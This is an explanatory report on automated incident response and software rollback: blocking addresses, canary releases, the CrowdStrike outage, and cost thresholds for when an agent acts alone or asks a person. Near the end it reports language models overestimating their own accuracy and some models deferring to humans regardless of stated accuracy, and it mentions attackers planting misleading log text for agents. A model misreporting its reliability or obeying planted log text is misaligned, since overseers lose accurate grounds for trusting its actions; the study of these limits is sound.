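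In the fourth case, from 2025, an organisation had Defender on some of its domain controllers and another company's product on the rest. Microsoft reports that the attackers encrypted only the controllers with the other product. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a controlled comparison, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Microsoft chose all four examples, and all are successes. They show that automatic containment can work within minutes when few people are watching, but not how often it targets the wrong computer.

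### Why rare attackers make precision difficult

A precision of 99% is harder to reach than it sounds, because most of the addresses and accounts that a detector examines are harmless.

Suppose a service receives traffic from 1,000,000 addresses a day, of which 1,000 are hostile. Its detector blocks 99% of the hostile addresses and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others. That makes 990 hostile addresses and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so even with these low error rates, slightly more than half of all its blocks are wrong.

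In general, if *p* is the share of addresses that are hostile, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless addresses that the detector flags, then

precision = (*p* × *r*) ÷ (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Catching more attackers would barely improve precision. If the detector caught every attacker, it would make 1,000 correct blocks and 999 wrong ones, raising precision from 49.8% to 50.0%. To reach 99% precision with 990 correct blocks, it could make only ten wrong ones. It would have to flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless addresses, a hundred times fewer than it does now.

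The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the quality of the detector alone and forgetting how rare the thing it detects is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) examined this problem in software that looks for break-ins and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits what such software can achieve. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that a low enough rate may in some cases be unattainable.

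The result depends heavily on how many attackers there are. Here is the same detector on four different days, each with a million addresses:

| Hostile addresses | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 900 | 99% |

A detector's precision depends on the environment it runs in, so a vendor's figure for all customers together may not hold for any one of them. If a detector has 99% precision overall, its precision would be about 91% at a company where attacks are ten times rarer but harmless unusual activity is just as common.

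Microsoft argues that a detection on a critical server is more likely to be real than one on other machines, because critical servers produce fewer harmless events that look suspicious.

It also explains why Defender waits for several signals. Suppose the service with 1,000 hostile addresses adds a second test, which catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless addresses. This test would be useless alone, because it would make about ten wrong blocks for each right one. If the service blocks only addresses that both tests flag, it makes about 980 right blocks and ten wrong ones. Precision is then 99%, and recall falls only from 99% to 98%.

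This works only if the two tests' errors are independent, and often they won't be. For example, a university's gateway may fail both a test for too many logins and a test for too many different devices because thousands of students are behind it, so the second test adds little.

Another option is to wait before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that set a waiting time. It points out that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, while ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. Waiting gives an attacker more time, so it suits slow password guessing better than ransomware. A mild first measure is often better. If the service sends a challenge to all 1,989 flagged addresses, the users behind the 999 harmless ones solve a puzzle and carry on.

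### Many people behind one address

So far each address has stood for one sender, either hostile or harmless. On today's internet that is often false.

IPv4, the older address format, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries ran out of unassigned ones in the early 2010s. Many internet providers therefore put a large number of customers behind one public address, which is called carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT). The customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. Providers also reassign addresses, so an address that an attacker used on Monday may belong to someone else on Tuesday.

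Ramanathan and colleagues measured how often shared or reassigned addresses ended up on blocklists in 2019 and 2020, following 151 public lists for 83 days. To find shared addresses, they contacted users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent and noted when several answered from the same address at once. To find reassigned ones, they searched the logs of small measuring devices in people's homes for devices whose address changed about once a day.

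About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and 53% contained at least one reassigned address, but such addresses made up a small part of the total. Of the 2.2 million addresses listed, the researchers identified about 30,000 (1.4%) as shared and 23,000 (1%) as reassigned. Their methods missed every shared address without several BitTorrent users online and every network without a measuring device, so the true shares were surely higher.

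Most of the shared addresses had only two detectable users, and the highest count was 78. On average, a shared address stayed listed for ten days and a reassigned one for three. Three days is a long time if the address passes to someone new every day, because the attacker has it only on the first. Some addresses stayed on a list for all 44 days of the longer of the two measurement periods, so they may have been listed for longer.

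More recent figures come from the network company Cloudflare, which sees a large share of the world's web traffic. In the October 2025 post *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed report that hundreds or even thousands of people may now share one IPv4 address. They trained a classifier to recognise CGNAT addresses by the variety of devices and destinations in their traffic, and it was right 98% of the time on test data.

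They then compared how websites treat CGNAT addresses and other addresses. On average, 7% of the requests from a CGNAT address came from bots, against 13.1% for other addresses. Yet Cloudflare's customers rate-limited the CGNAT addresses three times as often. Cloudflare's own bot detection showed no such bias. The likely cause is that site owners set limits per address, and an address shared by a thousand people reaches the limit sooner. The study doesn't establish how many of the rate-limited requests were legitimate, but the lower bot rate suggests that most were.

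Fail2ban's rule has the same problem. A limit of five failures in ten minutes works well for a single household. But suppose 2,000 customers of a mobile provider use a shop through one address. If one in 200 of them mistypes a password within the same ten minutes, the ten failures exceed the limit and the shop bans all 2,000, even though none of them is an attacker.

Mistaken blocks affect some regions more than others. North American and European organisations received the largest stocks of addresses decades ago, so providers elsewhere have to share each address among more customers. Giotsas and Fayed found heavy reliance on CGNAT in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, with especially many users per address in Africa. A company that tests its blocking rules on customers in Germany may see no problems, then lock out many legitimate users in Kenya with a single block.

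Shared addresses also make precision a poor measure of harm. If one of 800 people behind an address is guessing passwords, blocking the address counts as correct even though the other 799 people lose access. Suppose ten of the 990 right blocks in the example hit addresses with 500 users each. Those ten blocks would shut out almost 5,000 innocent people, about five times as many as the 999 wrong blocks if each of those affects one person. A system that acts alone should therefore estimate how many people use an address before blocking it, and count its mistakes in people as well as addresses.

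Traffic is similarly concentrated. PPC Land reports on a Stanford study of Cloudflare data from one day in February 2025, which covered about 196 million addresses after automated requests were removed. The busiest 5% of addresses sent 55% of all requests. On average, each sent more than 20 times as many requests as an address in the other 95%, so mistakenly blocking a busy address can stop far more requests than mistakenly blocking a typical one.

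For a shared address, a challenge or a limit on each account is usually better than a block. A service that counts failures per account and per browser, as well as per address, can slow down the one customer who is guessing without affecting the other 799. If the service has to block the address, a short block does less damage.

### Forged addresses

An attacker can also cause wrong blocks on purpose. The sender of a packet fills in the source address, and many networks forward the packet without checking that address. If a system blocks any address that appears to send hostile packets, an attacker can get another party blocked by sending such packets with that party's address as the source. The victim might be a customer, a supplier or a service that the defender depends on.

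The trick has a natural limit. Replies go to the real owner of the address, so the forger never sees them and normally can't complete an exchange that needs both sides. Logging in to a website requires such an exchange, which means that the failed logins in the earlier example almost certainly came from the address in the log. A flood of single packets offers no such assurance. A blocking system should give little weight to an address until the sender has shown that it can receive a reply. (Agents that read log text face a related problem, since attackers can write misleading text into the logs.)

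Letting blocks expire helps, because a victim whose address was forged regains access soon after the forged traffic stops. But an attacker who keeps sending can renew the block, and if bans lengthen for repeat offenders, the victim is blocked for longer each time. Never-block lists protect the defender's own servers and main partners, but no company can list every customer in advance. A challenge protects ordinary customers better, because it goes to the real owner of the address, who can answer it.

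## How does an automatic rollback work, and when does it fail to restore service?

Giving the command for a rollback is easy, but it is hard to ensure beforehand that the old version is still available, that software detects a bad release before many customers notice it, and that the old version can still run after the new one has been running.

### From release to rollback

In 2020, Amazon published a detailed account by one of its engineers, Clare Liguori, of how automatic rollback works without human supervision. AWS (2021) attached it to comments it sent to NIST on software security. At Amazon, a colleague reviews each code change before it enters the release process. Software then handles the release, and normally no developer looks at the change again.

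The rollback system stores every version as a package that nobody can alter, so it restores exactly the version that ran before. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a quicker but more expensive method called blue/green deployment, in which a company keeps two complete copies of a system and only one serves customers. The company installs the new version on the idle copy and, if that version fails, rolls back by sending traffic back to the other copy.

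Amazon first puts a new version on "one box", a single machine or container that handles at most 10% of the requests in its area. If nothing goes wrong, the deployment software updates the other machines, up to a third at a time, then moves on to larger and larger groups of regions. Amazon starts with a region that has little traffic, to limit the harm, then chooses a busy one, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code.

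Throughout the release, the software monitors an alarm that goes off when errors, delays or the load on the machines pass a fixed limit. The same alarm pages the engineer on duty and starts the rollback, which is often under way by the time the engineer responds. The one box also has its own alarm, because its errors barely affect the overall error rate. In Google's example, a version that fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic produces an overall error rate of 1%.

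Some faults appear slowly, such as a memory leak, in which a program gradually uses up a machine's memory. Amazon therefore waits at least one hour after the one box, 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later group. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. Amazon also avoids starting releases at night and on weekends, and many teams avoid Fridays, so that someone is available if a rollback needs manual help.

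Finally, the software or an engineer has to confirm that the service has recovered. Google's AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* warns about teams that can't see whether a service has restarted, and so don't know whether they still need to roll back.

If a serious alarm goes off for any of a team's services, Amazon's software rolls back all the releases that the team has in progress in that region, including those unrelated to the problem. The rule is imprecise by design. This seems reasonable because customers hardly notice when a harmless release arrives a day late, whereas they would notice a harmless address being blocked. AWS thus lets a fixed rule change AWS's own services without approval, but requires its language-model agent to get approval for every change to a customer's system.

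This kind of rollback is now standard. AWS sells it to customers as a feature of CodePipeline, its release tool. In a talk transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, two engineers from Amazon's S3 storage service describe releasing software to millions of servers in 39 regions.

### How many requests a comparison needs

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example gives its new version to 5% of customers and keeps everyone else on the old one as a control group. The old version fails 1% of requests and the new one 2%. The whole site's error rate rises only from 1% to 1.05%, so the software has to measure the two groups separately.

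Suppose also that it rolls back the release if the canary's error rate is 1.5% or more. How well this works depends on how many requests the canary has handled:

| Requests to the canary | Errors expected at 1% | Errors expected at 2% | Chance of rolling back a healthy release | Chance of passing the bad release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 26% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 8% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

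With 100 requests, the rule is little better than guessing. These figures also assume that requests fail independently. Real errors tend to come in bursts, so the shop would need more data than the table shows.

In one of Amazon's examples, the waiting condition is at least 100 requests to a particular function. That is enough to detect a severe fault. If the new version failed 20% of requests, the chance of seeing fewer than two errors in 100 would be less than one in 100 million. But 100 requests are far too few to detect that a small error rate has doubled.

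If the shop receives 20,000 requests an hour, a 5% canary handles 1,000 of them, so collecting 10,000 takes ten hours. A canary with half the traffic would need one hour. In both cases about 100 requests fail that would otherwise have succeeded, so for a mild fault the small canary only spreads the same harm over a longer time. It does reduce the harm from severe faults, which show up almost immediately, because they affect 5% of customers instead of half in the few minutes before the software reacts.

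The control group must run at the same time as the canary. If the shop's payment provider fails at five past two, customers on both versions get errors, the difference between the groups stays small, and the software doesn't roll back the release. Comparing the site before and after two o'clock would have made the release look responsible. Google calls before-and-after comparisons risky for this reason, and notes that a Monday release could be compared with a weekend.

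But a control group can also hide a fault. The two groups often share a database, and if the new version overloads it, customers on the old version suffer as well. Google's canary service, described in *Canary Analysis* (2018), tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, but not whether either is healthy. Google therefore advises teams to check absolute limits too.

Google recommends using at most about a dozen measurements to judge a new release, starting with those that track problems customers notice, such as failed requests and delays. Processor use is a poor choice for a website because a new version can use more processing power without causing customers any problems.

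### Checking every second

Engineers will be tempted to look at the results before the ten hours are up. With an ordinary statistical test, this raises the false-alarm rate. A 1% rate holds only if the engineer runs the test once, because each further look is another chance to mistake a run of bad luck for a fault in the new version.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix were doing this, and proposes a test that allows results to be checked any number of times. For each group, the test estimates a curve showing the share of videos that started within each possible delay. It draws a band of uncertainty around each curve and reports a fault once the bands separate in a way that indicates slower starts under the new release.

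The band has to be wider than for a single look. For *n* measurements and a false-alarm probability *α*, its half-width around one curve is

- for one look: √(ln(2/*α*) ÷ 2*n*)
- for any number of looks: 0.85 × √((ln ln(e*n*) + 0.8 × ln(1612/*α*)) ÷ *n*)

With 1,000 measurements and *α* = 1%, these are about 5 and 9 percentage points, so a team that wants to check continuously needs roughly three times as much data for a band of the same width.

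Netflix compares whole curves because an average can miss a fault. A release might leave the average delay unchanged but make the longest waits much longer, and the customers who already wait longest are probably the most likely to cancel.

In one case, the test took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. In another, it took 65 seconds to detect a small increase in delay. Netflix's previous method would have needed at least 30 minutes. The shop couldn't detect problems this quickly, because its canary receives only about 18 requests in 65 seconds. In both Netflix cases, the software alerted the developers, who then had to decide what to do.

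### One fault, hundreds of releases

A canary comparison is easiest to interpret when only one thing changes, and Google strongly advises running one canary at a time. Microsoft couldn't do that on Azure, its cloud service. By 2020 Azure had more than 300 releases a day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received several on the same day. When machines started crashing, Microsoft had to work out which release to stop.

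*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes Microsoft's system of the same name, a statistical detector from before the era of language-model agents. The system groups similar error messages, uses data from the past 30 days to forecast how often each group should occur, and flags a fault when the count is more than four standard deviations from the forecast.

It then looks for the responsible release in two ways. One is timing. On each machine, a fault counts as a vote for every component that Microsoft updated before the fault, and as a veto against every component updated after it. Gandalf adds up the votes *P* within four time windows (an hour, a day, three days, and everything since the release) and the vetoes *B* within three days. The score is

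Σ *w* × log((*P* − *B* + 1) ÷ (*B* + 1))

where the weight *w* is 8 for the shortest window, then 4, 2 and 1. An update with 30 faults after it and two before it gets a high score. With 30 after and 25 before, it gets none, because the faults were already common.

Gandalf also considers where each release was deployed. Suppose 100 machines show the same crash, 95 of them have just received a network update, and 40 have received a storage update. Gandalf ignores any release that reached fewer than 80% of the affected machines, so it rules out the storage update as the cause. In Microsoft's tests, this step and a rule that gradually discounts old releases improved precision the most.

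Another classifier, trained on past releases, decides whether enough machines and customers are affected to justify stopping the release. Gandalf checks for immediate faults every five minutes and for slower ones every hour, for up to 30 days. When Gandalf stops a release, it sends the evidence to the team, which handles the repair.

Li and colleagues report that Gandalf had a precision of 92.4% and a recall of 100% in 2018 for updates to the machines that host customers' programs. The recall figure means only that no bad release caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf may have missed smaller faults.

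For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf's reported precision is 94.9% and its reported recall is 99.8%, but the recall looks too high. Gandalf raised 39 incidents, two of them false alarms, and missed two real faults. If each incident stands for one release, it caught 37 of the 39 bad releases, a recall of about 95%. The 99.8% is close to the share of all releases (about 1,200) in which Gandalf didn't miss a fault. That share would be high even for a poor detector, since most releases are fine.

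Even so, 95% is a good result, and Gandalf was sometimes right when the engineers were wrong. In one case, a team insisted from experience that its update hadn't caused some failures, and the release manager overrode Gandalf's decision to stop the release. Gandalf flagged the update again at the next stage, and the team investigated further and found that the update was at fault. In another case, machines began crashing a day after a network update because its script had skipped one version of the hardware. Gandalf traced the crashes to that update although many other updates were in progress.

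Gandalf could also attribute a failure to the wrong release. In one case, a faulty update deleted a folder, which caused no trouble until a customer's system update tried to use that folder. Gandalf then attributed the failure to the customer's update.

### Where a language model helps

During a canary release, a fixed rule is usually enough to handle a rollback. The release already isolates the new version, so the software only has to compare two numbers and restore a known version.

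A language model becomes more useful once everybody has the new version, because no group is left on the old version for comparison. Suppose the shop discovers on Thursday that some discounts have been wrong since Tuesday, and it has made 40 changes in between. An agent can read the complaints, the error messages and the descriptions of all 40 changes, and find the two that involve discounts. Timing alone would narrow the list much less.

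The agent also has to name the exact version to remove. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that when Google evaluates its agents, it counts a proposed rollback as correct only if it matches the right program and version, so general advice to "roll back" scores nothing. The test is strict but fair, since an agent that rolls back the wrong program leaves the fault in place and may cause another.

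An agent needs access to the evidence to get this right. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) followed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, through real database faults at a large technology company. Lack of access held the agent back more than poor reasoning. Security controls kept it away from the live system, so engineers had to search logs and run database queries for it. In four incidents the agent also reasoned wrongly, and each time the correction came from evidence it couldn't obtain directly. This was one agent on one system, but it suggests that a company may gain more from giving its agent safe, read-only access than from waiting for a better model.

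### Data that the old version can't read

A rollback restores the program but not the data. According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the most common reason Amazon's teams can't roll back is a change in how programs store or exchange data.

Suppose the shop's new version compresses orders before saving them, and it saves 400 orders in the ten minutes before the rollback. The old version can't read those orders because it has no code to decompress them. The website may look healthy, but nobody is packing those 400 orders.

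Amazon avoids this by splitting such a change into two releases. Its example is a service that moves from one data format, XML, to another, JSON:

| Version | Reads | Writes | Can return to |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | XML | XML | – |
| V2 | XML and JSON | XML | V1 |
| V3 | XML and JSON | JSON | V2, but not V1 |

V2 lets every server read the new format without changing anything customers would notice. Amazon checks that all the servers have V2, then usually waits a few days until it is confident that it won't need V1 again, because V1 can't read what V3 writes. It then releases V3. If V3 fails, Amazon can roll back to V2 and still read all the data. The software also has to be able to read XML until another program has rewritten all the old data.

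An agent that chooses which version to restore needs a list of versions that are safe to return to. Without one, an agent that traces a fault to V2 while V3 is running might make the obvious choice and go back to V1, which would make the damage much worse. The list has to come from the programmers or from a test, because the fact that V1 used to work doesn't show that it can read the current data.

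Some incompatible changes are easy to overlook. AWS describes two servers that send each other a signal every five seconds to confirm that they are running. A programmer changes the interval to ten seconds by editing a single number in the code. While both versions are in use, during the release or a rollback, the server running the old version receives no signal for more than five seconds, treats the other server as down and closes the connection.

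Amazon therefore tests rollbacks instead of relying on people to spot such problems. It installs the new version on half of a test system, then on all of it, and then rolls back in the same two stages. Some of its earlier tests missed faults because they ran each service on a single server, so the two versions never ran side by side. According to a paper quoted by Willison (2022), the team behind DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, deliberately rolls back before every release because the restored system may differ from the original.

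### Effects outside the system

A rollback also can't undo effects that have already reached people outside the company. If the new version emailed 5,000 customers that their orders had been cancelled, or charged their cards twice, restoring the old version prevents further emails and charges but doesn't reverse the earlier ones. Somebody still has to write an apology and refund the money. This is residual harm, the damage that remains after an action has been undone.

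A canary release limits such damage, since a version that reaches 5% of customers can only email 5% of them. But the usual measurements may not reveal the fault, because the software records an email with the wrong content as a request that succeeded quickly.

### The CrowdStrike update

A fault can also prevent machines from receiving the fix. This happened on a very large scale in July 2024 to customers of CrowdStrike, a security company whose Falcon program watches each computer for attacks.

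According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a file of new detection settings for Windows at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that first connected after that were safe, but the file had already reached millions of others, and Windows crashed on them. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices ran critical services.

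CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the bug to settings that could refer to 21 inputs when the program on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier settings accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it. One of the new settings required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing input, accessed memory it wasn't allowed to read, and crashed Windows.

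Part of Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so that it can catch attacks that begin then. A crashed machine that restarted would therefore load the faulty file again and could crash before downloading the corrected one. GeekWire reported that the fix was to start each machine in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and delete the file. Ten days later, about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were online again.

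CrowdStrike rolled back the update fairly quickly, which protected every machine that the update hadn't reached. The rollback failed to restore service because it relied on the machines that the update had disabled. An agent can fail in the same way if it changes a network setting and then has to use that network to change it back.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to the settings files, which went to everyone. CrowdStrike says it trusted the new files partly because four earlier sets of the same type had worked without trouble.

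A canary release would almost certainly have caught the fault, since even a hundred crashing computers would be easy to notice. But the release software would have had to detect that the machines had stopped reporting, because a crashed machine doesn't report errors. Amazon's release software handles this by also rolling back when requests suddenly drop to zero. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for its settings files and lets customers choose when to receive them.

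### Rolling back too much

A rollback can also remove changes that the company needs. Suppose the shop makes five changes a day and takes two days to discover that one was faulty. Returning to the version from before that change also removes up to nine good ones. If one of those closed a security hole, the rollback would reopen it when attackers might know about it.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem (a pull request is a proposed code change). They expect it to get worse as AI writes more code. Some organisations are aiming for up to four times as many changes, and at that rate the shop would have made 40 in the same two days. The problem is worst for faults that take longer to appear, because more changes are made in the meantime.

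One proposed alternative is to switch off only the faulty feature. Programmers can add a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on or off while the program is running. If the shop's new discount feature is faulty, the shop can turn it off and keep everything else. This is fast and narrow enough to suit an agent, but it works only if a programmer added the flag beforehand and the old code still works without the feature. Changing a flag also carries some risk. Amazon releases flag changes with the same precautions as code, and the CrowdStrike file also contained settings rather than code.

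The other alternative is a targeted repair, in which AI writes a small correction and releases it on top of the current version. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that reliability engineers must adopt this approach, but they report no results for it. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a 2026 survey, cites a system called ORCA that repairs programs after incidents.

The main advantage of a rollback over a repair is that the old version has already run successfully with real customers. The repaired version has never run anywhere, so it needs its own canary release, and waiting for that can prolong the outage. When Amazon shortens the wait for an urgent change, it requires its most senior engineers to review the change and has people watch the release. An agent that writes and installs a repair on its own would skip both precautions, so for now it seems better to have the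 agent draft the repair and an engineer approve it.

Before choosing between these options, a team should know what a rollback would remove. AWS recommends comparing the current version with the one the team wants to restore, including changes to the libraries (code written by others) that each version uses. A language model is well suited to finding security fixes in this comparison, and it needs no permission to change anything. If a rollback would remove a security fix, the agent can look for a feature flag to switch off instead, or ask an engineer whether losing the fix is riskier than keeping the faulty release.

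## Why are narrow, reversible tasks easier to trust?

How sure an agent needs to be before it acts depends on how much harm a false positive would do compared with a missed attack.

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss that the action prevents if it is, and *C* the cost of the action if it isn't. On average,

- acting costs (1 − *p*) × *C*
- doing nothing costs *p* × *L*

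Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + benefit ÷ harm), which is the same formula with *L* as the benefit and *C* as the harm. If a treatment does nine times as much good to a sick patient as it does harm to a healthy one, a doctor should give it whenever the chance of disease is above 10%. In the paper's survey of 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, fewer chose to treat as the threshold rose, so the rule at least roughly describes how experts decide.

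An agent's *p* varies from case to case, and its average over the cases in which the agent acts is the agent's precision. A company can therefore use the threshold to work out how precise an agent has to be for a particular action.

### How long the mistake lasts

For an action that someone can undo,

*C* = harm per minute × minutes until someone undoes it + residual harm

Suppose a break-in would cost the online shop $100,000, and an agent can prevent it by blocking an address. If the address turns out to be a mobile provider's gateway, the block costs the shop $50 a minute in lost sales. The table compares this block with an irreversible action that costs $400,000 if it is wrong.

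| Mistake | *C* | Act only if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Block that someone lifts after 10 minutes | $500 | 0.5% |
| Block that nobody notices for 30 days | $2,160,000 | 96% |
| Irreversible action | $400,000 | 80% |

The two blocks differ only in how long they last. After about five and a half days, a mistaken block has done more harm than the irreversible action. Reversibility therefore lowers the threshold only if someone notices the mistake.

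Whether anyone notices a mistaken block depends on who is affected. An employee who can't log in phones the help desk within minutes, but customers who can't load a shop's website may buy elsewhere, and the only sign is a slight fall in sales.

An expiry time limits the cost of a mistake that nobody notices. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a theoretical paper on planning, defines an action as reversible within a budget *k* if undoing its effects costs at most *k*, and it separates the best-case cost from the worst-case cost. A block that stays until somebody lifts it costs little to undo only in the best case. A block that expires after an hour can cost the shop at most $3,000 in lost sales, which gives a threshold of about 3%. With a one-day expiry, the limit is $72,000 and the threshold is 42%.

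These figures assume that no harm remains after the block is lifted. If one of the customers was about to place a $5,000 order and went to a competitor instead, the ten-minute block costs $5,500 and the threshold rises from 0.5% to 5.2%. When people undo an action quickly, most of its cost may well come from harm that undoing it doesn't repair.

No company knows *L* and *C* exactly, but rough estimates are enough when mistakes are cheap. Even if the break-in would cost only $10,000, the threshold for the ten-minute block stays below 5%. The detector in the earlier base-rate example, which was wrong about half the time, would easily qualify for ten-minute blocks but would fall far short if its mistaken blocks lasted a month.

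### When a person could decide instead

So far the alternative to acting has been to do nothing. If an analyst is on duty, the agent can also ask. This costs *h*, the value of the analyst's time, and, if the threat is real, *W*, the damage that the attacker does while the alert waits. Assuming that the analyst always decides correctly, acting alone is cheaper than asking when

*p* > (*C* − *h*) ÷ (*C* + *W*)

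*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for decisions that can wait, for which *W* is zero and the threshold is 1 − *h* ÷ *C*.

In the ten-minute block example, if a review costs $20 and the attack is so slow that waiting does no damage, the agent should act alone only when *p* is above 96%. If the attacker does $20,000 of damage before the analyst gets to the alert, the threshold falls to 2.3%. A cheap undo therefore justifies leaving people out only if waiting is also costly, or if the mistake is so cheap that it isn't worth an analyst's time.

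In security, waiting often gives an attacker time to do more damage. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they broke into to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) also suggests that people have little time. It notes that ransomware can finish encrypting files in under five minutes, and that human decisions and approvals usually take up most of the response time.

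Faster software can't do much to shorten the delay from human review. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a research system that takes a median of 6.3 seconds to put an explained recommendation on an analyst's screen. The attacker can then keep going until the analyst has read it and made a decision.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared human review with automatic containment in a simulation of a large cloud company. Human review contained 32 of 73 attacks, with a median delay of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment cut the median delay to 8.9 minutes but contained only 17 attacks, and two of its 16 actions a day were wrong. That precision, about 88%, is more than enough for a ten-minute block but too low for one that lasts a month. A company can combine the two methods by letting the agent contain the attacks it has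 the best evidence for and leaving the rest to analysts.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the review takes longer, the agent can't wait for approval, so the choice is between letting it act alone and not automating the action.

An agent can also look for more evidence before it interrupts anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either search for missing information or put a question to a busy person, while the penalty for delay builds up. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask. That number grows with the penalty for submitting a question, and ranges from zero to six in one example. An agent that is unsure about a block might look up who owns the address, which takes seconds, before it wakes an analyst.

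### What counts as undoing an action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

- a complete record of the earlier state exists
- the agent has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state

Few actions meet all three conditions. Even a ten-minute block on an address fails the last one if a customer tried to log in during it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

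| Class | What it takes to recover | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent puts back the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or spend from a budget agreed beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
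| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone |

They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use, such as those for editing files or querying databases. Of the 203 that change anything, they rated 31 as restorable and 115 as irreversible.

They also put changes to access and availability in R3, so on their view an agent should ask every time before it suspends an account, isolates a laptop or restarts a service. Microsoft's Defender suspends accounts and isolates laptops without asking.

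Vallabhaneni and colleagues classify actions differently. Their system can end a login session or quarantine a mailbox by itself, but it needs approval to disconnect a computer from the network, which they treat as irreversible even though the computer can normally be reconnected. Both classifications seem to confuse whether an action can be undone with how much harm it does in the meantime. These are separate terms in the formula for *C* and should probably be estimated separately. Their requirement that the agent write a script for reversing each action it proposes is more useful, because an analyst can check how the action would be undone before approving it.

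People who agree on the definitions can still disagree about particular tools. Sufi later reviewed a sample with the help of an AI model and settled on ratings for 148 tools. Only 75 of these ratings matched the original list, and 67 were stricter.

Undoing an action can also cause harm. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a second person's edit to a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. The second person's work disappeared in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes kept that work, but when both edits were to the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. Similarly, in a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later, although the database then looked just as it had at the start.

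An agent that restores an hour-old copy of the firewall settings will remove any rule an engineer has added since. Before reversing its own change, an agent should therefore check whether anyone else has changed the same settings in the meantime.

### What narrowness adds

Reversibility lowers *C*. Narrowness mainly makes it possible to find out what *p* and *C* are.

The shop could tell an agent to roll back the latest release if it has doubled the error rate, or it could tell the agent to keep the website working. The first instruction gives the agent only one action, so engineers can work out beforehand what happens if the agent is wrong. They can easily check whether a rollback succeeded by seeing whether the error rate falls. Because the shop makes several releases a day, it soon has many similar cases from which to estimate *p*. The agent also only needs permission to switch between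 versions, which limits the damage if its reasoning goes badly wrong. An agent told to keep the website working might need to change almost anything, and hardly any two of its cases would be alike.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes this kind of independent check among five properties that should determine how far to automate an action. It ranks reversibility as the most important because it "converts an error into a cost", though the thirty-day block shows how much harm a reversible error can still do. Another property is whether an adversary can influence the agent's inputs. A long track record is therefore limited evidence in security, because an agent that was right in 990 of 1,000 ordinary cases may still be wrong nearly every time an attacker tries to fool it.

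Past cases matter because the obvious alternative, asking the model how sure it is, works badly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. Each model received the accuracy of a simple statistical prediction, made its own prediction, and then chose whether to go ahead or pass the decision to a person.

The models differed widely in how readily they acted without asking. GPT-5-mini was as likely to go ahead as to ask when the stated accuracy was 53%. For two other models, this estimated break-even point was above 100%, so they tended to ask however high the stated accuracy was. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its break-even point. When the researchers left out the stated accuracy, the models overestimated their own accuracy in about two-thirds of the model-condition combinations.

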